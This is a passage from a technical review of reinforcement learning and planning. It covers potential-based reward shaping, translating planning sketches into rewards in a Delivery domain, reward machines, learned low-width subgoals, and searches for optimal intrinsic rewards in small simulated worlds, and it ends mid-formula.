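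E[extrinsic return of the agent when it learns from R].

This is the optimal reward problem, which *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, approaches from the viewpoint of evolution. The extrinsic reward is one of the candidates, so the best R can never do worse than it. Sorg and colleagues claim that the best R often does strictly better if the agent is bounded, meaning that it has limits of the kinds above. They conjecture that an unbounded agent would gain no advantage, because it could already make the most of the extrinsic reward.

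One of their simulations shows how a reward can improve behaviour by changing the optimum. An agent looks for food in a small grid with a dark room in the middle, where its sensor can't distinguish two neighbouring cells. Trained on the extrinsic reward, the agent keeps entering the room and coming out on the same side. The best reward they found penalizes the agent for visiting places where its predictions are poor, so it takes the longer route around the room and eats more. An agent that could keep track of its position would have no reason to avoid the room, and the same penalty could make it perform worse.

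Designers often use added rewards that lack the invariance guarantee. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) write in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that potential-based shaping is rarely used, and *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successes in robotics have relied on simpler rewards that can change the optimal policy. These successes don't show that changing the optimal policy helped, since the same robots might have learned as well with potential-based shaping.

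If Sorg and colleagues are right, what a reward should contain depends on the agent as well as the domain. The planning answer also depends on the agent, because "low width" assumes a bounded agent that searches with IW(1) or IW(2). An agent with poor sensors may need a reward for avoiding dark rooms, which no sketch written for IW would include.

### Turning the Delivery sketch into a reward

The Delivery domain is only an illustration of how a sketch translates into a reward. The example assumes that the robot can drop a package in any cell and can take delivered packages away again. The number of undelivered packages is u. The width-1 sketch has one rule for picking up an undelivered package, which makes H true and leaves u unchanged, and one for delivering a package, which lowers u.

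The obvious reward gives 1 whenever a single step matches a rule. The robot can pick up a package, drop it, and pick it up again, receiving 1 every two steps. With γ = 0.99, repeating this forever gives a discounted return of about 50. Delivering three packages properly gives only six of these rewards, so unless the extrinsic reward is very large, the robot gets a higher return by never delivering anything.

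The sketch has no such loop, because the planner compares each new state with the last subgoal it reached. Once the robot holds a package, dropping it and picking it up again is no improvement on that subgoal. The naive reward compares each state with the one a single step earlier, when the robot's hand was empty, so it counts the second pickup as an improvement.

One fix is to give the reward function a memory that stores the values of H and u at the last subgoal. The function gives a reward of 1 when the current state satisfies a rule that compares it with the stored values, and then updates those values. In a problem with three packages, the robot can earn this reward at most six times. The agent also needs to observe the memory, since otherwise two situations that look identical to the agent would give different rewards.

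The other repair is to use a potential, Φ = H − 2u, where H is 1 if true and 0 if false. With γ = 1, the added reward at each step is the change in Φ. Picking up an undelivered package raises Φ by 1, and dropping it on the way lowers Φ by 1. Delivering it lowers both H and u by 1, so Φ rises by 1 again. With three packages, Φ starts at −6 and ends at 0, so the added rewards total 6 whatever route the agent takes.

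Suppose the robot picks up a package, drops it, picks it up again, delivers it, takes it off the target, and delivers it once more:

| Step | Single-step match | With memory | Potential, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop on the way | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Pick up again | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deliver | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Take off the target | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Deliver again | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

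Both repairs give a total of 2 for one delivered package, however clumsily the robot goes about it.

The potential H − 2u is minus the length of the longest chain of subgoals still ahead. With u packages left and an empty hand, that chain has 2u subgoals, a pick-up and a delivery for each package. If the robot is holding a package, the chain has 2u − 1. The same definition works for any terminating sketch, because termination rules out endless chains and every subgoal reached shortens the longest one by at least 1. In other domains, though, the length may be hard to compute.

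Of the two repairs, the potential preserves the best policies, but the memory-based reward may change them if there is discounting. Discounting makes earlier pick-ups worth more, so the memory-based reward can favour collecting a nearby package first even when starting with another would finish the whole job sooner. SIW_R has the same weakness.

With discounting, the potential also rewards standing still in a state of negative potential. If γ = 0.99, a robot that stands still in a state of potential −6 receives 0.99 × (−6) + 6 = 0.06 at each step. Picking up a package and dropping it earns the same total as standing still for two steps, about 0.12, so the loop still offers no advantage. But a new agent that expects zero reward from untried actions may keep standing still for the 0.06, even though the shaping doesn't change the best policy.

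A potential also cannot teach an agent the task by itself. Under the conditions of the theorem, the rewards derived from Φ add up to the same total for every policy, so an agent trained only on them would have no reason to prefer delivering packages to standing still. In experiments like those of Zheng and colleagues, where the agent learns from the intrinsic reward alone, that reward therefore has to include an incentive to finish the task as well as any help with subgoals.

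### What a reward without memory cannot do, and why a learned one may look different

These constructions show that a reward can encode a sketch, but they also show a limit on memoryless rewards, which depend only on the current step. In the table, the two pick-ups can be the same step, with the robot and package in the same cells. The memory-based reward is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, which no function of the step alone can match. So if the agent can undo a subgoal, a memoryless reward can't credit it exactly once, although a potential-based reward gives the same total by subtracting reward when the agent undoes the subgoal.

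A reward that checks one step at a time against a rule can also miss subgoals altogether. Suppose the rule is to go from having no key and being away from the door to having the key and standing beside the door. If the key is elsewhere in the room, no single action makes both changes, so the agent never receives the reward. A potential that is higher in states where the agent has the key and is beside the door would reward reaching the subgoal.

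The potential may need more information than the sketch's features provide. In the Towers of Hanoi, any long solution repeats combinations of the policy's four features, so no function of those features can rise on every move. A potential based on the number of remaining moves would work, but it has to depend on the positions of all the disks.

Where a reward for a sketch exists, so do many others. The potential H − 5u also rises with every pick-up and delivery, but it gives a reward of 4 for a delivery. The potential −u rewards only deliveries and matches the width-2 sketch. The potential H − 2u − 0.01d, where d is the distance to the robot's next destination (either the nearest undelivered package or the target), gives a small reward for almost every useful move. On a map of the grid, it would look like a smooth slope, while H − 2u would show isolated rewards at packages and the target.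 All of these potentials leave the best policies unchanged.

A learned reward therefore need not look like a sketch, even if it serves the same purpose. Final behaviour can't distinguish potential-based rewards from one another, because adding any of them leaves the best policies unchanged. Yu and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward from an expert's behaviour even though several rewards can explain that behaviour. A better test is to add up the learned reward along many paths, in problems of different sizes, and check whether the total rises when the agent reaches a subgoal and falls when it undoes one.

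### How much learning intermediate rewards save

Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, measured the benefit of subgoal rewards in sweeps of value iteration. The algorithm starts every state at a value of 0. In each sweep, it sets each state's value to the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted next-state value that any action gives. Information about a reward therefore spreads back one step per sweep.

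If only the goal gives a reward, a state d steps away keeps the value 0 until sweep d, so the agent can find its way from the start once the number of sweeps equals the distance to the goal. If every route to the goal passes through the same subgoals in the same order, and each subgoal also gives a reward, the agent only has to find the next subgoal from wherever it is. The number of sweeps needed then falls to the longest gap between consecutive rewards. In the paper's example, a 4 by 4 maze with two subgoals, it falls from 8 to 3.

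The theorem requires "one-way" subgoals, which the agent can reach at most once per episode. Zhai and colleagues give an example of what can happen without this condition. The agent receives 10 for reaching the goal and 100 every time it enters an intermediate state, where it can stay by walking into a wall. With γ = 0.9, the agent stays there forever, however many sweeps the algorithm makes. One-way subgoals serve the same purpose as acyclicity in a sketch, and a memory-based reward has the same effect because it rewards each subgoal at most once.

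If several routes lead to the goal through different subgoals, intermediate rewards still help under certain conditions. One condition is that the final reward is not too large compared with the intermediate ones. The agent goes to the nearest subgoal each time, so it may miss the shortest route.

Their experiment with a small Pacman game used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state from experience. Winning paid 10 and losing cost 10. The table gives the percentage of games won after different amounts of training:

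| Extra reward | After 500 episodes | After 1,000 | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.6 | 96.0 |
| 1 per food pellet | 33.0 | 78.0 | 98.4 |
| 10 per food pellet | 57.8 | 93.6 | 97.9 |
| 1 per pellet and 1 per step survived | 1.9 | 2.5 | 12.9 |

Rewarding the agent for eating pellets, a one-way subgoal, made a large difference early on but very little by the end. The agent rewarded for surviving each step, which it can do repeatedly, concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating.

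The number of sweeps value iteration needs depends on the distance to the goal, while a problem's width is the number of facts the search must track together. In a corridor of 1,000 cells with the robot at one end and the goal at the other, the width is only 1, but value iteration needs 999 sweeps. If ten switches all have to be on and each action turns on one, ten sweeps are enough, but the width is 10, because no smaller group of facts identifies the final state.

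This difference affects which subgoals are worth rewarding. A reward halfway along the corridor cuts the number of sweeps roughly in half, but the width stays at 1 because each half still has width 1. A function learned to speed up value iteration or a similar learner may well reward halfway points that there is no reason to choose based on width. With the switches, both measures lead to the same subgoals, since rewarding each switch leaves gaps of one step and a sketch whose subgoal is one more switch has width 0.

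The number of sweeps also leaves out the work in each sweep, which covers every state. In the Delivery problem with five packages on a 10 by 10 grid, rewards for pick-ups and deliveries might reduce the sweeps from at most about 190 to at most about 19, if the robot could not undo its subgoals. But every sweep would still cover about a trillion states, while IW(1) with the width-1 sketch expands at most 606 states per search. Adding a reward doesn't let value iteration ignore most combinations of facts.

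Gupta and colleagues studied how shaping can reduce the number of states an agent explores. Their method starts from an estimate Ṽ of the best return from each state, with the guarantee that the true value V* is at most βṼ. The closer β is to 1, the better the estimate. They use the estimate to scale down exploration bonuses in unpromising states and to cap the agent's own value estimates at βṼ, but they don't add it to the reward.

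For example, suppose the best return from the agent's current state is 15, and one action gives no reward and leads to a state with Ṽ = 6. If β = 2, the return after that action is at most 12, so the action can't be best. After a few tries the agent stops choosing it, and stops visiting any state it can reach only through such actions. A large enough β would raise the cap to 15 or more, and the agent would have to keep exploring.

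Gupta and colleagues measure regret, the total return the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. In simplified form, their bound on regret after T episodes has one term that grows with log T and another that grows with √T. Only states that the estimate can't rule out contribute to the √T term. In simulated mazes, shaping helped most when the agent started in the middle of a double corridor with the goal on one side, since the estimate could rule out the other side. It helped less in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Small errors in the estimate made little difference, but large ones slowed learning considerably in the corridors.

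This measure is closer to width than the number of sweeps is, because both width and regret bounds of this kind concern how much of the problem the agent must explore. However, Gupta and colleagues count whole states, and the number left to explore may still be exponential in the number of objects. Their bound also depends on how well the potential estimates V*. A sketch potential such as H − 2u may be a poor estimate in their sense, because it puts states in a sensible order but does not measure how many steps each subgoal takes. These theorems show that rewards help when they are close together or when they steer the agent away from large parts of the problem, but not that subgoals of low width are the best ones to reward.

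### Reward machines

Reward machines, introduced in 2018, are another way to write down subgoals, this one designed for reinforcement learning. A reward machine is a finite automaton with a small number of internal states. It moves between them when certain events occur and gives a reward on each move. For example, a machine for the locked room could start in "no key yet", move to "key found" when the robot picks up the key, and reward the agent for the door only from that state. The agent's policy depends on the machine's state as well as the room's, so the machine provides the memory that a simple reward lacks.

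Bonet and Geffner see reward machines and sketches as closely related, with four differences. A reward machine describes an explicit sequence of goals, such as "do X, then Y, then Z", while a sketch describes structure implicit in the final goal. Sketches need only features of the state, without the extra variables and combined state space that reward machines require. Sketches also come with the theory of width, which indicates where to split a problem, and with the termination test.

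The second difference is smaller for a learning agent than for a planner. SIW_R stores the last subgoal and starts a new search from there, so it needs no combined state space. A learning agent that receives the memory-based Delivery reward has to know what is stored in that memory, so it needs the same kind of combined state as a reward machine, and only the potential avoids this need.

Delivery also shows when a finite machine can replace a sketch. If delivered packages stay delivered, two internal states are enough for any number of packages, one that rewards the next pick-up and one that rewards the next delivery. If the robot can take packages off the target, this machine has a loop, because the robot can remove a package, drop it elsewhere, and collect both rewards for it again. To prevent that, the machine has to count the deliveries it has already rewarded, so it needs more internal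 states for more packages. The sketch uses the same two rules for any number of packages, because u is a feature of the problem and does not have to be stored in internal states.

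## Planning experiments that learn subgoals and check them

Experiments on the planning account of subgoals test whether a program can find general low-width subgoals from small examples, and whether those subgoals still work in much larger problems. The subgoals guide a search rather than forming part of a reward, so the experiments cannot show what a learned reward contains.

### Sketches written by hand

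In 2021, Drexler and colleagues chose domains that can be solved quickly, but not by SIW, the planner that achieves the goal facts one at a time. They wrote a sketch by hand for each domain. In *Expressing and Exploiting Subgoal Structure in Classical Planning Using Sketches*, Drexler, Seipp and Geffner (2024) proved the widths of all seven sketches and added harder test problems.

SIW fails in these domains for two reasons. In some, a single goal is too wide. In TPP, the Travelling Purchaser Problem, trucks buy goods at markets and take them to a depot. If no market stocks enough of some good, the search has to keep track of purchases at several markets at once. In other domains, achieving one goal interferes with another. In Childsnack, the task is to make and serve sandwiches to children, some of whom are allergic to gluten. SIW may serve the gluten-free sandwiches to children who could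 eat any kind, and then have none left for the allergic children. In Grid, the robot may put a key on its target cell and later need the same key to open a lock.

The table shows how many problems SIW solved with and without the sketches, within 30 minutes and 3 GiB of memory. Neither version could run a search wider than IW(2). The standard problems come from the International Planning Competition, and the harder ones from a newer collection called Autoscale.

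| Domain | Sketch width | Standard, no sketch | Standard, sketch | Harder, no sketch | Harder, sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing drinks) | 2 | 0 of 40 | 40 | 0 of 30 | 30 |
| Childsnack | 1 | 0 of 20 | 20 | 0 of 30 | 30 |
| Driverlog (drivers, trucks, packages) | 1 | 7 of 20 | 20 | 1 of 30 | 30 |
| Floortile (robots painting tiles) | 2 | 0 of 40 | 40 | 1 of 30 | 15 |
| Grid | 2 | 2 of 5 | 5 | 4 of 30 | 9 |
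| Schedule (shaping and painting objects) | 0 | 78 of 150 | 150 | none in set | none in set |
| TPP | 1 | 21 of 30 | 30 | 11 of 30 | 21 |

Most of the failures on the harder problems have little to do with the subgoals. In TPP, the planner ran out of memory while listing all possible facts and actions, before it began searching. A second implementation that doesn't list them in advance solved all 30 problems. Memory was also the obstacle in Grid, where LAMA, a strong general-purpose planner, solved 17 problems without a sketch. In Floortile, the searches were too slow despite the polynomial bound, which can still be large.

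The sketches contain a good deal of human insight. In Floortile, robots can paint themselves into a corner, and one of the sketch's two features is true exactly when the problem is still solvable. Hand analysis is also easy to get wrong. In 2021 Drexler and colleagues put the width of the Grid sketch at 1, overlooking that the robot can exchange the key it is holding for one on the floor. If it delivers a key this way, it may pick up another that was already in the right place, so the number of misplaced keys doesn't fall. The search therefore has to track the pair "key on its target cell and hand empty", which makes the width 2, though it would be 1 without the exchange action.

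### Learning the rules with a solver

In 2022 Drexler and colleagues had a program write the sketches. Its inputs are a domain, a bound k on the width, and a set of training problems with at most 10,000 states each, small enough to explore completely. The program first builds a pool of candidate features by combining the basic terms of the domain in all ways up to a certain complexity. One such feature might be "the number of balls in room A". A solver called Clingo then looks for a set of at most six rules that meets these conditions in the training problems:

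- From every state that is neither a goal nor a dead end, there is a subgoal that a search can reach by tracking at most k facts together.
- Whichever shortest plan the search finds for that subgoal, the state at the end satisfies one of the rules.
- If a rule would accept a dead end, there is a proper subgoal closer by, so the search stops there first.
- Moving from subgoal to subgoal never leads back to an earlier state.

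Many sketches may satisfy these conditions. Clingo picks the one with the lowest total of rules and feature complexity, on the principle that a simpler sketch is more likely to hold in general.

The program gives the solver training problems incrementally. It starts with an empty sketch, finds the smallest problem on which the current sketch fails, adds that problem and solves again. One to three problems were enough in every domain. For the width-1 Delivery sketch, Clingo needed one problem with 96 states and selected two of 474 features. The learned sketch has two rules, like the hand-written one.

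Drexler and colleagues tested the program on nine domains. It found sketches of width 1 in all nine and of width 2 in eight, but policies (width 0) in only six. They then ran each width-1 sketch on 30 larger problems from its domain, and it solved all of them. No search in these tests needed a k above the chosen bound. Some of these problems are hard for general-purpose planners such as LAMA, which solved only 9 of the 30 in Childsnack and none in Spanner. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor and has to collect enough spanners on the way to tighten the nuts at the end.

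The learned rules are short enough to read. In Gripper, a robot with two grippers carries balls from room A to room B. The width-1 sketch uses the number of balls in room A and the total number lying in the two rooms. One rule's subgoal is to reduce the number in room A, which means picking up a ball. The other's is to increase the total lying in the two rooms while the number in room A stays the same, which is only possible by dropping a ball in room B. The sketch has no feature for holding a ball because the two counts already contain that information.

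Because the rules are readable, Drexler and colleagues could also prove by hand that the learned sketches for Gripper, Childsnack, Miconic (an elevator domain) and a Blocksworld task have no cycles and keep their width in problems of any size. The proofs are useful because the solver's guarantees cover only the training problems. Even on those problems, it guarantees a condition slightly weaker than true width, since the search may reach a subgoal by a longer path than necessary.

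On 32 processor cores, seven of the nine width-1 sketches took less than two minutes to learn, and the one for Delivery took about nine. The sketch for Childsnack took 63 hours and 122 GiB of memory. Learning policies tended to require more computing resources than learning sketches. For the task of putting one given block on another, learning a policy took nearly four hours, while learning a width-1 sketch took 105 seconds. In Delivery, the program ran out of resources before finding a policy. One would expect this difference if a sketch can leave out details that the search recovers.

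The simplest sketch does not always produce short plans. When the task is to clear a given block, the learned policy lets the gripper unstack blocks from any tower, including towers unrelated to the goal. It always succeeds, but its plans are about three times as long as LAMA's.

### Learning subgoals by deep reinforcement learning

The feature pool limits what the solver can express, and a larger pool makes the solver's task harder. Aichmüller and Geffner avoid both the pool and the solver by treating a search as a single move. From the current state, they run IW(k) until it stops and collect all the states it reached. A neural network assigns a probability to each one, and the agent jumps to one of them. Reinforcement learning trains the network to reach the goal in as few jumps as possible, regardless of how many actions each jump takes. The states the agent jumps to are the subgoals.

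This works because of the link between policies and sketches. A policy that solves every problem made of such jumps avoids dead ends and cycles, so its subgoals do too. IW(k) can reach each subgoal by construction, although that doesn't strictly prove a width of at most k.

The network is a graph neural network, which passes information between objects that appear in the same facts, so it can handle any number of objects. Aichmüller and Geffner trained it on small problems for up to 48 hours per domain on one graphics processor. They trained five copies and kept the one that did best on a separate validation set. For comparison, they retrained an earlier method by Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner that uses the same kind of network to learn ordinary policies, where each move is one action. The table gives the number of larger test problems solved, out of 40 per domain. In the fourth column, the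 planner is not allowed to choose the same subgoal state twice.

| Domain | Policy (width 0) | Width 1 | Width 1, no repeats | Width 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, one tower | 40 | 39 | 40 | 40 |
| Blocksworld, several towers | 40 | 32 | 39 | 40 |
| Childsnack | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Delivery | 35 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Grid | 11 | 23 | 38 | 38 |
| Gripper | 38 | 40 | 40 | not run |
| Logistics (trucks and planes) | 6 | 10 | 24 | 40 |
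| Miconic | 40 | 40 | 40 | not run |
| Reward (collecting items on a grid) | 8 | 40 | 40 | not run |
| Spanner | 37 | 40 | 40 | not run |
| Visitall (visiting cells on a grid) | 17 | 40 | 40 | not run |

The Reward domain shows most clearly how subgoals help. The test grids are up to 25 by 25 cells, and the network's 30 layers limit how far information can travel across them. Aichmüller and Geffner think this is why the policy often fails without subgoals, since it has to choose the right direction at every step. With subgoals, the network only has to pick an item to collect, and IW(1) finds the way there.

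Width 2 made a large difference in Grid and Logistics, and Aichmüller and Geffner are not sure why. Earlier work had shown that networks of this kind cannot represent a general policy for either domain, and they suggest that the networks may also be unable to represent width-1 subgoals. With width 2, the search handles more of the problem and the network has less to represent. The rule-learning program found no sketch for these two domains at either width.

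The fourth column needs careful reading. In Grid, forbidding repeated subgoals at width 1 raised the number of solved problems from 23 to 38, the same as with width 2. But the average number of subgoals per solved problem rose from 7 to 71, compared with 3 at width 2, and the plans were ten times as long as LAMA's. The planner seems to have wandered from state to state until it came across the goal, which is not visible from the success rate alone.

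### Reading the subgoals back

The trained network scores candidate states and contains no readable rules, so Aichmüller and Geffner inferred the rules from its choices. They counted the subgoals in each test problem and compared the count with the number of objects. In Delivery, the width-1 model used exactly two subgoals per package and the width-2 model used exactly one. The plans confirm that every subgoal at width 1 ends with a pick-up or a delivery, and that one search at width 2 covers both.

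They then tested the width-1 Delivery model on much larger problems than it was trained on. The training grids had up to 9 by 9 cells, up to four packages and one robot. On grids of up to 20 by 20 cells, with up to 25 packages and four robots, the model still used two subgoals per package.

Other domains gave less tidy results. In Gripper, the robot first fills both grippers and then alternates between dropping one ball and fetching another. Until the last trip, it carries two balls but delivers only one per crossing, so its plans are about a third longer than necessary. In Spanner, the worker sometimes stops at a subgoal that consists only of walking, and often collects more spanners than there are nuts. Aichmüller and Geffner conjecture that the walking is a by-product of training and that the network may be unable to compute exactly how many spanners are needed.

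The researchers couldn't find any rules that describe the subgoals in Blocksworld. One test problem was to rearrange a tower of 20 blocks, with 19 goal facts of the form "block x is on block y". The width-1 model used 30 subgoals and the width-2 model used 9. The width-2 model could use fewer subgoals than there were goal facts because a single IW(2) search can sometimes put two blocks in place. But its plan took about twice as many actions, because it kept building side towers and later taking them apart. Across all the single-tower problems, the width-1 model averaged 21 subgoals and 80 actions, and the width-2 model averaged 9 subgoals and 133 actions.

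The longer plans follow from the training objective. Since the objective counts every jump equally, the agent has no reason to fetch a nearby package before a distant one. It learns the subgoals that minimize the number of searches, and a different objective could lead to different subgoals in the same domain.

These experiments show which subgoals each model learned, which a learning curve could not show. Both Delivery models solved all 40 test problems, with plans of similar length (52 actions on average at width 1 and 57 at width 2), so they would look the same on a plot of problems solved. Only by reading the lists of subgoals can we see that picking up a package is a subgoal in one model and not in the other. Because the planner runs a search for each subgoal, anyone can also check that IW(1) or IW(2) is enough to reach it, in problems much larger than those used for training.

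Both methods require low width from the start, though. Drexler and colleagues gave the solver a width bound as a constraint, and Aichmüller and Geffner's agent can only jump to states that IW(k) reaches. The experiments show that general subgoals of low width exist in these domains and that two different methods can learn them. They don't test whether a learner without such a constraint would find low-width subgoals, which is what we would need to know about a learned intrinsic reward. The domains also favour the theory, since most are standard benchmarks already known to have fast solutions.

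### The distance from a planner to a reward

None of these systems learns an intrinsic reward for an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. Aichmüller and Geffner's method comes closest, because part of its network estimates how many jumps remain before the goal. In a Delivery problem with u undelivered packages, the negative of an accurate estimate would be H − 2u at width 1 (where H is 1 while the robot holds a package and 0 otherwise) and −u at width 2. These are the same potentials that turn the two Delivery sketches into shaping rewards, so the negated estimate could serve as a potential for an agent that moves one action at a time. Aichmüller and Geffner don't try this, and errors in the estimate could make the reward less helpful than one computed from the exact formulas.

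Their agent also avoids most of the difficulty that intrinsic rewards are meant to relieve, because it has two advantages that an ordinary agent with a sparse reward lacks. Its starting states in training come from anywhere in a small problem, so it doesn't have to find its own way to the rare states near the goal. It can also reach a package in a single jump.

One of their arguments does apply directly to reinforcement learning. Some methods that learn options (reusable skills) or other two-level policies limit each subgoal to a fixed number of steps, such as eight. Aichmüller and Geffner object that such a limit doesn't carry over to larger problems. On a big grid the next package may be 15 steps away, so the limit rules out "holding a package" as a subgoal, although its width is still 1.

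All the systems described here receive the state as a list of facts, along with a description of every action. Aichmüller and Geffner also had to add facts marking which goals were still unachieved, because training didn't produce usable subgoals without them. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026), which continues this line of work, also stays within classical planning. Width-based search does not strictly need the state as a list of facts. Nguyen cites a 2019 conference paper, *Deep Policies for Width-Based Planning in Pixel Domains*, that applies it to images. But planning from images is a different task from learning subgoals that hold across a whole domain. To learn such subgoals from images, a program would also have to learn features such as "the number of undelivered packages" from them.

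## Searches over reward functions in small worlds

The planning experiments restricted programs to low-width subgoals. To find out what a good reward contains without that restriction, a researcher can train agents in a small world on thousands of reward functions and examine the one whose agents did best.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues define the problem with four ingredients: an agent A, including its learning algorithm; a set R of candidate reward functions; a probability distribution P over environments; and a fitness function F, which scores the history of a whole lifetime. The optimal reward function is

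r* = arg max over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], where E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩.

To score a candidate r, the researcher draws an environment E from P, lets a new agent learn from r for one lifetime in E, and applies F to the resulting history h. The average of these scores over many environments estimates the expectation. In the experiments below, F adds up the extrinsic reward, or measures how often the agent earned it during training.

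A longer life or a new environment can change which reward is best, and "best" only ever means best among the candidates in R.

Singh and colleagues expected the search to find a reward that captures what all the environments have in common, leaving each agent to learn what is particular to its own environment, such as where things are. The first half of this hypothesis is close to what Bonet and Geffner mean by "general" subgoals.

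### Rewards for drinking and for opening boxes

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) reports the earliest of these experiments. An agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6 by 6 grid divided into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. Each meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, and after a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The locations of the food and water vary between lifetimes but not within one.

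The candidate rewards could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, and the researchers tried 3,240 ways of assigning values to the four combinations. The best function gave −0.05 per step for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0.5 or 1 just after a meal. A hungry agent therefore received 0.04 more per step when it wasn't thirsty, although water has no fitness value of its own.

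Every function that beat the best reward based only on eating also penalized thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties worked. Some functions kept the agent free of thirst for more of its life, but it then spent too little time eating, so balancing the subgoal against eating mattered as much as choosing the right subgoal.

In 2010 Singh and colleagues reported a harder version with two boxes in place of the food and water. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half open for one step, and the agent has to eat during that step or the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent used Q-learning with a separate value for every combination of state and action. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and on the state of each box but not on the agent's position.

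They ran the experiment with two kinds of lifetime. In one, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The best reward functions were:

| State of the agent and boxes | Food throughout | Food only in second half |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
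| Hungry, one box half open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Both functions reward the agent for opening a box, which brings no fitness by itself. Compared with the state just before, opening a box raises the reward by 0.12 to 0.25 when there is food throughout, and by 0.04 when there is food only in the second half. The higher reward for eating while both boxes are open also favours an agent that has recently visited the other box. Agents trained on the best reward ran back and forth between the boxes, which takes less than ten steps on average. Agents rewarded only for eating tended to wait beside one box for it to close, which takes ten steps.

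The negative values also make the agent explore more. Its estimates start near zero, so a small loss on every ordinary step makes the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't. The best reward based only on eating also included a small penalty, −0.005 or −0.01 for every step without a meal. Rewards that gave zero for those steps did much worse. The best function's advantage over the best eating-only reward therefore has to come from the additional distinctions it makes, chiefly the reward for opening boxes.

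No food appears for the first 10,000 steps, so the extrinsic reward gives the agent no information. The agent still learns the way to the boxes because it gets an intrinsic reward for opening them. When food appears, this agent starts eating at nearly its full rate, while an agent rewarded only for eating still has to discover that boxes contain food. Singh and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping would not reliably have this effect, because its influence fades as the agent learns, and the habit of opening boxes may fade before the food arrives.

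The agent's life of 10,000 steps is too short for it to learn the best behaviour. Singh and colleagues note that with a much longer life and unchanging conditions, a simple reward for eating would eventually teach it that behaviour. So the reward for opening boxes reflects a subgoal common to every layout, and it is useful because it speeds up learning. The answer that Bonet and Geffner favour and the one they criticize are both correct for this agent.

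However, the researchers chose the features themselves. They had already identified the state of a box as relevant, so the search only had to find that opening a box should be rewarded.

### A best reward that pays for exploration

In their other 2010 experiment, the best reward Singh and colleagues found did not resemble a subgoal. A simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a 3 by 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from that spot. Once the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors.

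This agent learns a model of its world and plans with it at every step. The model treats what the bird currently observes as the full state, so it cannot represent which corridors the bird has already checked. After the bird finds a worm somewhere, the model keeps predicting worms there. Better planning would not help, because the model is wrong.

The candidate rewards were mixtures of two features. One was 1 when the bird had just eaten and 0 otherwise. The other was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in a lifetime:

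| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The best reward is mainly an exploration bonus. The bird needs this bonus throughout its life because the worm keeps moving, and the bonus changes the bird's final behaviour as well as how soon it learns. As Sorg and colleagues argue, a reward can make up for an agent's limitations.

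This is evidence against the view that the best reward for every agent consists of subgoals, but eating was the only subgoal that any of the candidates rewarded. By a rough calculation, a bird that remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal could find a worm about every nine steps, or about 1,100 in a lifetime. A reward for reaching an unchecked corridor end might do better than the exploration bonus, if the agent had the memory to use it.

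### Larger spaces of rewards

Trying every candidate is feasible only if there are few features and few values. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, instead used genetic programming, which generates small programs by altering and recombining the best ones. In the world with food and water, the evolved rewards beat the best of the 3,240 functions. Adding two or four irrelevant random inputs slowed the search only slightly. According to Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, such searches are most useful when agents face a range of environments, when the environment changes, or when agents' lives are short. The experiments with boxes combined all three conditions. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, had language models write and revise the reward programs.

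Larger searches also make it easier to select a reward by luck. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) searched for schedules that vary the weights of three hand-designed bonuses during training. The search trained each candidate with only one random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. On one task, two of the four search methods selected schedules that scored zero in seven of ten later runs. Their average return was 0.27, compared with 0.87 for the task reward alone.

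### A search over four drives

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, took more precautions against this problem and tested the selected reward on a task the search had not used. In the Minigrid task DoorKey-8x8, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. In UnlockPickup, also from Minigrid, it has to unlock a door and pick up a box behind it. The held-out Minigrid task, KeyCorridorS3R2, has several rooms, and the agent has to get a key from a side room with a closed door and pick up a ball behind a locked door.

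Each candidate reward has four "needs", one for each of four events: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and toggling a door or box. A new view is a 7 by 7 view of the surroundings that the agent hasn't yet seen in the episode. Toggling means opening or closing a door, or opening a box. The needs are numbers between 0 and 1 that start each episode at 0.5. An event lowers its need by a fixed relief, and a need may also grow by a fixed amount at every step. If hₖ is the level of need k and wₖ its weight, the total drive and the intrinsic reward for a step are

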